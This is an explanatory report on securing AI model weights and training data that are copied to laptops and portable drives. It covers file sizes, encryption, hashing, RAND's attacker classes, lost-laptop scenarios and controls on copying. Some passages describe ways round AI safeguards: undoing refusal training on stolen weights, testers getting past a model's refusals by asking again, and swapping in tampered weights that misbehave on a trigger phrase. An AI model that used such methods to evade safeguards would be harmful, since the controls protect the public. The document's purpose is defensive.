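# Protecting model weights and training data carried on laptops and removable media

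## What is carried off-site, and what encryption does

An off-site copy of an AI model is a copy on a device outside the premises that the model's owner controls, usually a laptop or portable drive. A model is a set of files, which are easy to copy. In a data centre, guards, access logs and network monitoring help protect those files. A drive carried off-site has none of these protections, so the owner has to protect the copy before it leaves, mostly by encrypting it. The same applies to training data, which travels on the same devices.

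### Weights, checkpoints, adapters and training sets

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them over many layers with billions of fixed numbers called weights, or parameters, and uses the result to predict the next word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit the training data. In a study of how to secure weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) describes them as the point where all the costly ingredients of AI development come together: computing power, data and improvements in method. By RAND's account, someone who obtains the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together, and enough computing power to run the model. An attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

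A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Many checkpoints hold both the weights and data for resuming training.

An adapter is a file that changes how an existing model behaves and is much smaller than the model itself. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to them. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million numbers, LoRA might store the correction as two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and multiply them to get a full-sized one. The thin tables hold 262,144 numbers in total, 0.4 per cent of the original. For a whole model of 70 billion parameters, the adapter might come to a few hundred megabytes. An adapter is useless without its base model, but if the base model is free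 to download, the adapter is the only part that is secret.

Training sets vary more in size than anything else here. RAND repeats a rumour that the training set for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, exceeded 10 terabytes (TB). A set of 50,000 examples for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a narrow task) takes up 200 megabytes at 4 kilobytes per example. The smaller set may well be more sensitive. RAND points out that developers often scrape their bulk data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A fine-tuning set, however, can consist of a hospital's records or a firm's internal documents.

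People take model weights and training data off-site for ordinary reasons. An engineer working from home wants an adapter and a sample of data on the laptop to debug a fault. If a customer's network is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks), somebody has to carry the weights in. Survey crews record data where the connection is too slow to upload it, and send the drives back. A research partner may need the full weights to test a model, the training data to study its contents, or a checkpoint to continue training.

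### How large the files are

The size of a weight file follows from a short formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The number of bytes per parameter depends on how precisely the developer stores each one. Two bytes (16 bits) is a common choice, and at that precision a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes (GB). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a recent French model with one trillion parameters, which would take 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) at one byte each. Actual file sizes are close to these estimates. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, at 958.52 GB.

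Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of the release. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2 but takes up well under twice the space because its weights are in a 4-bit format. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists the format as MXFP4. At half a byte per parameter, the formula gives 1.4 TB. The rest is overhead, because MXFP4 adds a scaling factor to every block of 32 weights and developers usually leave some parts of a model at higher precision.

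Portable drives have easily kept up with this. The Crucial X10 holds 8 TB, enough for five copies of Kimi K3, measures 65 by 50 by 9.9 millimetres and weighs 42 grams, according to The SSD Review's *Crucial X10 8TB USB 3.2 Gen 2×2 Portable SSD Review*. Samsung rates a slower 8 TB portable drive at up to 460 megabytes a second, and copying all of Kimi K3 at that speed would take just under an hour. The Crucial drive reads at up to 2,100 megabytes a second, which would reduce the time to about twelve minutes, though TechRadar's *I can't believe Crucial managed to squeeze 8TB into something barely bigger* warns that few users will see that speed in practice.

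The size of frontier models helps defenders much less against copying to a drive than against theft over a network. RAND treats size as an advantage for the defender because terabytes are harder to copy or steal unnoticed. That is a fair assumption for a network link, where such a long transfer stands out, but copying to a drive plugged into a machine that holds the files bypasses the link that defenders are watching.

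Carrying a model is also far easier than running it. Moonshot released the weights of a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It too has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculated that the weights would need about 5.6 TB at 16 bits or 1.4 TB at 4 bits, which is too large for practically any single consumer graphics card. The largest models therefore tend to be carried off-site only to be moved to another data centre. On a laptop, people are more likely to use a small model, an adapter or a slice of data.

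Users can shrink the files further by storing each weight in fewer bits, though this usually reduces quality. The page for *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026), a version that a member of the public compressed to an average of 2.673 bits per weight, lists its size as 864.81 GiB, down from 1,453.8 GiB. A GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes, so in the terabytes that drive makers use, the sizes are 0.93 TB and 1.56 TB. Anyone who keeps an inventory of copies has to account for both units, since the same file can appear under two sizes.

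Resuming training takes several times more space than running the model, because it requires extra data that running the model does not. The optimiser, the routine that calculates how much to change each weight, relies on a record of earlier steps. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. Developers usually also keep a 4-byte master copy of each weight, because rounding to two bytes would erase small changes. These three 4-byte numbers total 12 bytes per parameter, which increases the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 840 GB. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with an optimiser called Muon, which keeps only one running average for most weights and so needs closer to 8 bytes per parameter. For a model as large as Kimi K3, 8 to 12 bytes per parameter comes to 22 to 34 TB, or three to five of the 8 TB drives.

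### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers sort data into three states: at rest on a drive, in transit over a network, and in use in a computer's working memory while the processor calculates with it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist for organisations that build AI systems, has separate entries for each state: encryption and access controls for data at rest, encryption for data moving between models and applications, and a protected area of the machine for data in use.

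Data on a drive in a courier's van is still "at rest", even though the drive is moving. Anyone who takes the drive gets exactly what the owner stored on it. Encryption works well in this case because nobody needs to read the files during the trip.

Data in use is hard to protect because software has to decrypt a model's weights into memory before running them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models. Confidential computing reduces this exposure on machines that support it, by running the program in hardware-protected memory designed to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. On an ordinary laptop, a thief who snatches the machine while its owner is logged in, or malicious software already running on it, can read the files however good the drive's encryption is.

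Engineers also distinguish confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can read the data, from integrity, which means that nobody can change it without the owner finding out. A thief who copies a drive overnight and returns it unchanged has broken only confidentiality. Someone who replaces the weights on a drive with an altered version has broken integrity, even if they learn nothing from the drive, and the recipient then runs a model that misbehaves when given a certain phrase. Tampering with training data causes harm later, in any model the developer trains on it.

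### Keys, hashes and signatures

Encryption scrambles data using a key, which is a secret number. If the same key scrambles and unscrambles the data, it is a symmetric key. The standard symmetric method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. It takes the data 16 bytes at a time and puts each block through a series of rounds, fourteen for a 256-bit key. Each round swaps bytes for others according to a fixed table, shuffles them and mixes in material from the key. Software that has the key can run the rounds backwards to recover the data. For anyone without the key, no published practical method is much better than guessing, and a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Drives that encrypt data this way are now ordinary products. Kingston, for example, sells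 a portable drive with 256-bit AES built into the hardware.

Once 1.56 TB of weights are encrypted with AES, the owner only has to keep a 32-byte key secret, and can send it by a different route from the drive. Attackers therefore look for the key, or for the password that unlocks it, instead of trying to break AES.

AES by itself does little to protect data from tampering. Kingston's drive, like most disk encryption, uses AES in a mode called XTS. If someone alters one encrypted block in this mode, it decrypts to 16 bytes of garbage, and the owner gets no warning. In a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, for example, that would corrupt eight weights. The attacker cannot control what the garbage will be, which limits the harm.

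A symmetric key has to reach the recipient in secret, which is awkward between organisations that have never dealt with each other. A key pair avoids this problem. The recipient's software generates two linked numbers, a public key that the recipient can give to anyone and a private key that the recipient keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The calculation is slow and suits short messages, so in practice a sender encrypts the weights with AES and then encrypts only the AES key with the public key. The sender still has to check that the public key belongs to the recipient, since an impostor can generate a key pair too.

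A hash is a short value that software computes from a file of any size, without a key. A common kind, SHA-256, is 256 bits long and usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody has yet found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face displays these hashes for large files, including *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors*, a 4.86 GB weight file from yukiontheiceberg that is one of 27 making up a model. A person who has carried the file to another machine can compute the hash again there and compare it with the one on the site. The check is reliable only if the reference hash is, since someone who can replace a file on a drive can also replace a hash saved beside it.

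A digital signature deals with that problem by using a private key. The signer hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature against the file, and nobody can forge a signature for an altered file without the private key. Signing doesn't hide the file's contents, so an owner who wants both secrecy and proof of origin has to encrypt the files and sign them.

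### Open and closed weights

How much protection a copy needs depends on whether the model is open or closed. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, explains that customers can reach a closed model only through its developer's paid service, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Losing a single drive that holds a closed model's weights can therefore end the developer's control over who uses the model. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of an open model, and it is hard to disagree, since anyone who stole a drive with Kimi K3 on it could have downloaded the same weights.

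Integrity matters just as much for open weights. A hospital that carries an open model into an air-gapped network does not need to keep the weights secret, but it does need them to be the ones the developer published. If the files are exact copies, it can check this by comparing their hashes with the developer's published values. A compressed version has a different hash, so it cannot be checked this way. The page for *Kimi K3 GGUF* records which revision of Moonshot's files the conversion started from, which is good practice, but a user has to either repeat the conversion to verify the result or trust the person who did it. Any private adapter or patient records on the same drive still need to be kept secret.

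### The stages of a copy's life

An off-site copy is made, stored, moved, opened and destroyed. Someone makes it by exporting files from the organisation's systems to a device, and this is the easiest moment to leave out what the recipient does not need and to encrypt, hash and sign the rest. The copy then stays on the laptop or drive, often for longer than the job requires. It travels in a bag or with a courier, sometimes across a border. Once someone opens it at the destination, the key and the readable data are on the same machine. People forget destruction most easily, because the work is finished by then. In its checklist, RAND asks organisations to track and destroy decommissioned hardware because others might recover model weights or sensitive data from discarded equipment.

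## Why model weights are worth stealing, and who might take them

Anyone who recovers a model's weights from a lost or discarded drive gets the result of the training without paying for it, and running a model costs far less than training one. A thief can also remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved, and the developer cannot recall the copy. But free models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so there is less reason to steal weights than these facts suggest.

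### What a thief gains

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are pieces of text averaging three quarters of a word. At half a cent per thousand, a thief would have to generate 15.6 trillion tokens before spending as much as GPT-4's training reportedly cost. (RAND also gives the running cost as $0.0065 per word, which must be a mistake for per thousand words.) Newer models cost more to use. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for its Claude Fable 5 model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. Even at that price, which includes any profit Anthropic makes, $78 million would buy 1.56 trillion tokens.

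Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's architecture or parameter count. That might slow down someone who had only the raw weights, but people normally keep a description of the architecture in the same folder, because the software that runs the model needs it.

Stolen weights can also free a thief from the developer's restrictions, a benefit that is harder to price. In 2026 the leading developers began to sell models with some of their abilities blocked. Anthropic's June system card (2026), the safety document that accompanies a release, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Anyone can buy Fable 5, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that guardrails stop it from answering certain queries, including some on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's system passes those queries to a different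 model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and at first Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. This rerouting happens outside the model, so someone who ran stolen weights on their own machine would not encounter it.

OpenAI went through a similar process with its model Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

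- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. In another test, which covered 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it found and exploited two more that nobody had reported. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

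OpenAI protects the released version in several layers. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them in tests with prompts designed to get round this training, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate programs called classifiers to screen what users ask and what the model does, sets tighter limits on accounts that look risky, and looks for abuse after the fact. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The other layers work because every request passes through OpenAI's systems.

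In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to a model, and that someone with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI was writing about models that developers give away, but a thief with a closed model's weights is in the same technical position.

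The claims about Astra's abilities come from the company that sells it, which has some interest in making it sound powerful. AISI has no such interest, and it also describes the April 2026 jump in hacking ability of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest it has seen.

A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has taken. How far the damage spreads depends on the thief. A spy agency would probably keep its copy to itself, while someone who posts the files online gives them to everybody. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. These were Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral, and both leaked through people the developer had allowed to have a copy. Thefts that stay secret are much harder to count. Many of the national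 security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

### Whether the theft is worth the trouble

The most obvious objection is that a thief could download a model nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, so by then a thief who had taken GPT-5 at its release would have had no better a model than anyone could download.

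AISI found similar gaps in hacking ability. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Open models have also become useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's revenue.

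The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026, at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

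Even a lead of a few months matters in security. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. Anyone who steals a new model's weights can get that ability without waiting. The lead is longer still for unreleased models, because estimates based on release dates leave out the time a model spends in internal use. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese hackers have strong incentives to steal such models. The objection is therefore convincing for a year-old model but much less so for a week-old checkpoint.

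A rival might also imitate a model instead of stealing it. In distillation, the imitator sends many questions to the public version, collects the answers and trains another model on them. At Fable 5's price, a billion tokens of answers would cost $50,000, though training the imitation costs extra. In 2024, RAND's experts gave even a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of succeeding this way, but they agreed that the estimate was very uncertain, and RAND expected that it could change rapidly.

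Imitating a model may well be a better option than stealing its weights for someone who wants its ordinary skills. It works poorly for restricted skills, because when an imitator asks Fable 5 a blocked question about hacking, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The imitator also has to keep using accounts that the developer can watch and close.

Large models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, needs at least twelve Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each, which in practice means two servers of eight. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the two servers cost about $1,150 a day. That puts running a model of this size beyond most casual thieves, but it is a minor expense for a company and a negligible one for a state. Many smaller models fit on a single graphics card.

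A competitor that wants to build its own next model may care more about methods than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to its study of weights, covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In the same paper, RAND notes that weights are easier to protect because an organisation can keep them in one place. Copying them to a laptop loses part of that advantage, and the same laptop probably holds code and notes too.

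### RAND's classes of attacker

How much protection a copy needs depends on who is likely to try to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind an operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

The last two columns of the table give RAND's scores for two ways of getting at an off-site copy: physically accessing devices away from the organisation's premises, and finding an extra copy that is less well protected than the main one.

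| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | Devices elsewhere | Less secure copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | 2 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | 1 | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 3 | 3 |
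| OC4 | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed hacking groups | 4 | 5 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 3 means 40 to 60 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent.

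RAND interviewed 32 people for the study. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six others worked on information security for governments, and six worked in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, from these interviews and published sources, and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing real passwords and keys, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four cover unusual routes to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. RAND included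 a vector if it found a real case, if several experts reported cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented on a new kind of attack thought it likely.

The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They imagined a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A 4 for devices elsewhere therefore means that an intelligence agency has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights, not of leaving with a usable model. A low score is less reassuring when many people try. If each of ten independent attempts has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent.

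The scores are approximate. RAND describes them as the rough centre of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely on physical access and the recruitment of people, which matter most for a laptop outside the office. RAND also thinks the scores may be too low, since the most capable attackers probably have unpublished methods. The rise from one class of attacker to the next is a safer guide than any single score. For devices outside the office, the steep rise comes at OC3, the first class that includes organised groups and insiders.

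RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on the attacker classes, so a system at SL3 should probably withstand OC3. RAND assigned each defence to the level matching the weakest class that scored above 1 on the relevant attack, then adjusted the result with its experts. By that rule, protection for devices elsewhere would start at SL3, though RAND already lists disk encryption at SL2. SL2 does not attempt to cover insiders, whom RAND names as one of the biggest risks for an organisation at that level.

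An organisation that cannot defend against every state still has to judge how much it would interest a state. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 standard (OC4) operations a year, whereas only a handful of targets ever justify a top-priority (OC5) operation. A developer with an unreleased frontier model could plausibly be the target of an OC4 operation. A hospital with a fine-tuned open model has more reason to worry about theft by criminals or its own staff.

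### Laptops in homes, hotels and airports

RAND's attack vector on devices in other locations covers attackers who look for an organisation's equipment elsewhere because its premises are well guarded. The simplest methods are breaking into an employee's home, stealing a laptop, or plugging something into it in a public place. RAND notes that a USB cable with a hidden chip that can give an attacker remote control of a computer costs as little as $180. An attacker can also ask to use an employee's phone for an urgent call, then install something on it.

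States often get access to devices at airports, sometimes on the pretext of a security inspection. Both states and other capable attackers can reach devices that travellers leave in hotel rooms. Attackers can also get themselves invited into a home where someone keeps a work laptop. RAND mentions cleaners, plumbers, guests and one-night stands, any of whom may be alone with the laptop for a few minutes.

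RAND considers drive encryption helpful but not sufficient. An attacker who has copied an encrypted drive might film the owner typing the password and use it later to unlock the copy. The computer's working memory is usually unencrypted, so an attacker who can copy it may not need the password. Even a locked laptop, and sometimes one that is switched off, can be vulnerable. An attacker could also leave behind software or a small device that collects data the next time the owner logs in.

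RAND gives two real examples of travellers' devices being targeted. US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he returned from Chile, and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. News outlets also reported a suspicion, never publicly confirmed, that someone had copied the contents of US commerce secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop during his visit to China in late 2007. Neither case involved AI. They are good evidence that states take an interest in travellers' devices, but we can infer little from them about how often anyone succeeds in taking data.

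Physical theft carries more risk of arrest than hacking from abroad. But RAND points out that where a device or building is easy to reach, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk. Almost 12 per cent of the breaches in a set of more than 20,000 American data breaches made public by government bodies involved some physical element, though the compilers may define "physical" more broadly than RAND does.

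### Why leaked training data does different harm

RAND's study did not cover the secrecy of training data. A leak of weights loses the developer its investment and may expose the public to a dangerous model without safeguards, but a leak of training data often harms people who have no connection to the developer. In one case RAND lists, a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Those records were not training data, but a fine-tuning set made from patient files would expose people in the same way, and patients cannot change their diagnoses after a leak.

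Losing licensed works or trade secrets can put a developer in breach of contract. A publisher that licenses its archive for training will usually forbid the developer to pass it on, so losing a drive that holds the archive may be a breach even if nobody ever reads the drive. If the drive holds a customer's internal designs, the customer may lose more than the developer, because many countries protect a trade secret only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable care to protect it.

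Training data is easier to exploit than model weights. RAND's experts left open whether part of a model's weights would be of any use to a thief, but a single patient's file can do harm on its own. Reading the data takes no special hardware. It also does not go out of date when someone releases a better model, so old medical records can still be dangerous long after the weights stored with them have become worthless.

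Bulk text from public websites is less sensitive, though the choice of what to include can reveal something about the developer's methods. Weights can also leak training data, because models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them in response to the right prompt.

### One lost laptop

Suppose an engineer leaves a laptop on a train. Its encrypted disk holds 50,000 patient notes that a hospital supplied for fine-tuning, and an unreleased model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The laptop is asleep, with the lid closed.

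A casual thief wants the hardware and, faced with a password prompt, will most likely erase the disk and sell the machine. If the disk is not encrypted, the thief might never recognise the weights, although a model this small would run on a good gaming computer. The patient notes would be readable at once, and the thief could sell them or threaten to publish them. Casual theft is therefore a greater risk to the data than to the weights, and ordinary disk encryption removes most of that risk.

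An insider who takes the laptop has a large advantage over an outsider. A colleague may know the engineer's password or be able to persuade the help desk to hand over a recovery key, and knows which folder to open. The insider could perhaps copy the same files at the office, but the company's logs might record it. An outsider can also bribe or extort an insider. RAND's experts gave bribery and extortion a 4 at OC3, higher than the 3 for getting at a device directly.

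A competitor has the staff to recognise the model and the hardware to run it. It would learn how far the other company had got, and perhaps something about the methods used. Selling a service based on the stolen model would be risky, since former employees talk and courts can demand documents. The model's advantage might also last only months. The patient notes would mostly be a legal danger to the competitor. Many firms would return the laptop, but a professional industrial espionage organisation, which RAND places in OC3, would not.

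A state would prefer to take the data without the engineer noticing. Its agents could copy the encrypted disk, hand the laptop in at the lost-property office and try to get the password later. A small model may not interest them much, but the engineer's access to the company's network would. They might also want the medical history of anyone they wanted to pressure who appears in the notes. If the state had hired a local thief to take the laptop, the company would see only an ordinary theft.

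## Deciding whether a copy may leave the premises

If the engineer who lost a laptop on the train had left the patient notes and the model on the company's servers, the company would have lost only the laptop. Not making a copy is the strongest protection. But people usually want a copy for a good reason, so the owner has to work out whether those people can do the same job without one.

### Where RAND would keep the weights

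RAND's storage rules get stricter with each security level. At SL1, staff must keep sensitive files on the organisation's own devices and accounts, which allows work laptops. At SL2, weights may exist only on servers, which rules out laptops, and nobody may copy them as an ordinary file on an ordinary file system. Researchers may make copies on other servers, but the organisation must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

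At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places and employees cannot add another. Even authorised users cannot read the files directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead:

- They use functions that the security team has checked, which take an input and return only the model's output. The checking matters, because someone could call a function that returns a single weight over and over until they had the whole model.
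- They run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data can come out, for example to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year.
- They work in a closed room, on a computer with no network and no working USB or Bluetooth, while guards stop anyone from carrying electronic devices in or out.

RAND proposes an output quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to extract a 1 TB model. RAND also advises assuming that a thief would keep only 4 bits of each weight, which would cut a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size and the time to 21 years. But RAND would allow up to 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could extract the compressed model in five months. Their combined quota would be 600 GB a year, sixty times the 1 per cent limit, so the quotas in RAND's example are too high for its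 own rule.

Output limits also do little to protect small files. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, or four months of one researcher's quota. An adapter of a few hundred megabytes fits within a single month's quota. RAND concedes that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

SL4 extends the limit to every connection out of the place where the weights are kept, and builds it into the hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables, so that an attacker with a stolen administrator password cannot raise it. Staff also remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and leave phones, laptops and memory sticks outside. RAND's example limit at this level is 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or about 400 tokens a second at four bytes each, which is enough for a research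 team but too little for a busy public service.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to that work. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. At SL3, RAND settled on 100 people for the server with limited output, 50 for the closed room and 20 who can make copies.

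Practice was looser, at least in 2025. Lisa Thiergart mentioned in *Security* (2025), a talk about data centres and closed models, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected them to move the weights back into data centres. She co-leads an industry task force of about 40 people preparing for SL5, so she may well know, but she gave no names or numbers. She also estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A developer with weights on laptops has not finished SL2, unless perhaps the laptops held only small or old models that it did not count.

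### Doing the work without a copy

Remote access is the closest substitute for a copy. The files stay on the server, and the user's laptop receives only text or a picture of the screen. The user needs a steady connection, so they cannot work on a plane. They may also have to give up familiar tools. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights. The organisation has to turn off file transfer and the shared clipboard, or users can copy files through the remote session. Someone could still photograph the screen, which is impractical for stealing billions of weights but enough to capture one patient's record.

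An engineer testing software around a model can often use a smaller open model instead of the real weights, but a small model will not reproduce a fault that appears only when a large one is spread over sixteen processors. Another option is a file of random numbers arranged like the real weights. It loads and runs at the same speed, and a thief would learn only the model's architecture from it. Its output is nonsense, so it does not help with diagnosing a fault in the model's answers.

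If the recipient already has the base model, the owner can send just an adapter. The recipient needs the same version of the base model that the adapter was trained on, since the adapter may work poorly with another. If the base model is open, sending the adapter alone only saves space.

The simplest way to protect training data is to take less of it. The engineer on the train had 50,000 patient notes and might have managed with 500. But a small sample can miss a rare fault. If one note in a thousand triggers the fault, the chance that 500 random notes include none of them is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61 per cent. It would be better to run the software on the server first and take only the notes that fail.

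Removing names and other identifying details, known as de-identification, reduces the harm from a leak but does not eliminate it. A rare diagnosis and a date of admission may be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone. Free text is especially hard to de-identify because doctors mention relatives, employers and places mid-sentence. Thorough removal takes time and can delete details that the engineer needs, such as the dates that put a patient's notes in order. Invented records that are not derived from real ones avoid the privacy problem, but they contain only the unusual cases that their author thought of.

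Sometimes none of this works. A customer with an air-gapped network needs the actual weights, and a survey crew's drives hold the only recording of what the crew saw. In those cases the owner has to allow the copy but can leave out whatever the recipient does not need.

### Stopping copies that nobody approved

A policy against copying does little good if anyone can plug in a drive. At SL3 and above, RAND wants software to enforce such rules wherever possible, for example by disabling USB ports for unapproved devices. To show what happens when rules depend on people, it cites the millions of emails mistakenly sent to Mali's .ml addresses instead of the US military's .mil addresses.

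An organisation can block USB storage altogether or keep a list of approved drives, called an allow-list. When someone plugs in a drive, it reports codes for its maker and model, and usually a serial number. Management software compares these with the list and blocks any drive that isn't on it. This stops careless copying and most casual theft, but it is weaker against a skilled insider, who could use a device built to report false codes. An approved drive can also carry files that nobody approved, so the software should record what people copy as well as where. Blocking USB storage also doesn't prevent uploads to a website.

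For deliberate copies of the full weights, RAND requires approval at SL3 from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, all of which stay inside the organisation's access controls, an arrangement that suits a second data centre far better than a laptop. Approval by two people only works if the system blocks the release of the files without it, and it fails if an attacker has taken over both approvers' computers. At SL4, RAND deals with a similar problem by imposing a delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code that guards the weights, so that nobody can propose and approve a change overnight. The same delay would be sensible for an export to a portable drive.

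A register lets the organisation know later which copies it has to worry about. A useful entry records the model version and its hash, the serial number of the drive, who holds the copy and why, who approved it, and the date by which the holder must return or erase it. The register lists only the copies that people report, so someone also has to look for unreported ones. Searching for known hashes finds exact copies but misses compressed or converted models, so the search should also cover unusually large files and common weight formats.

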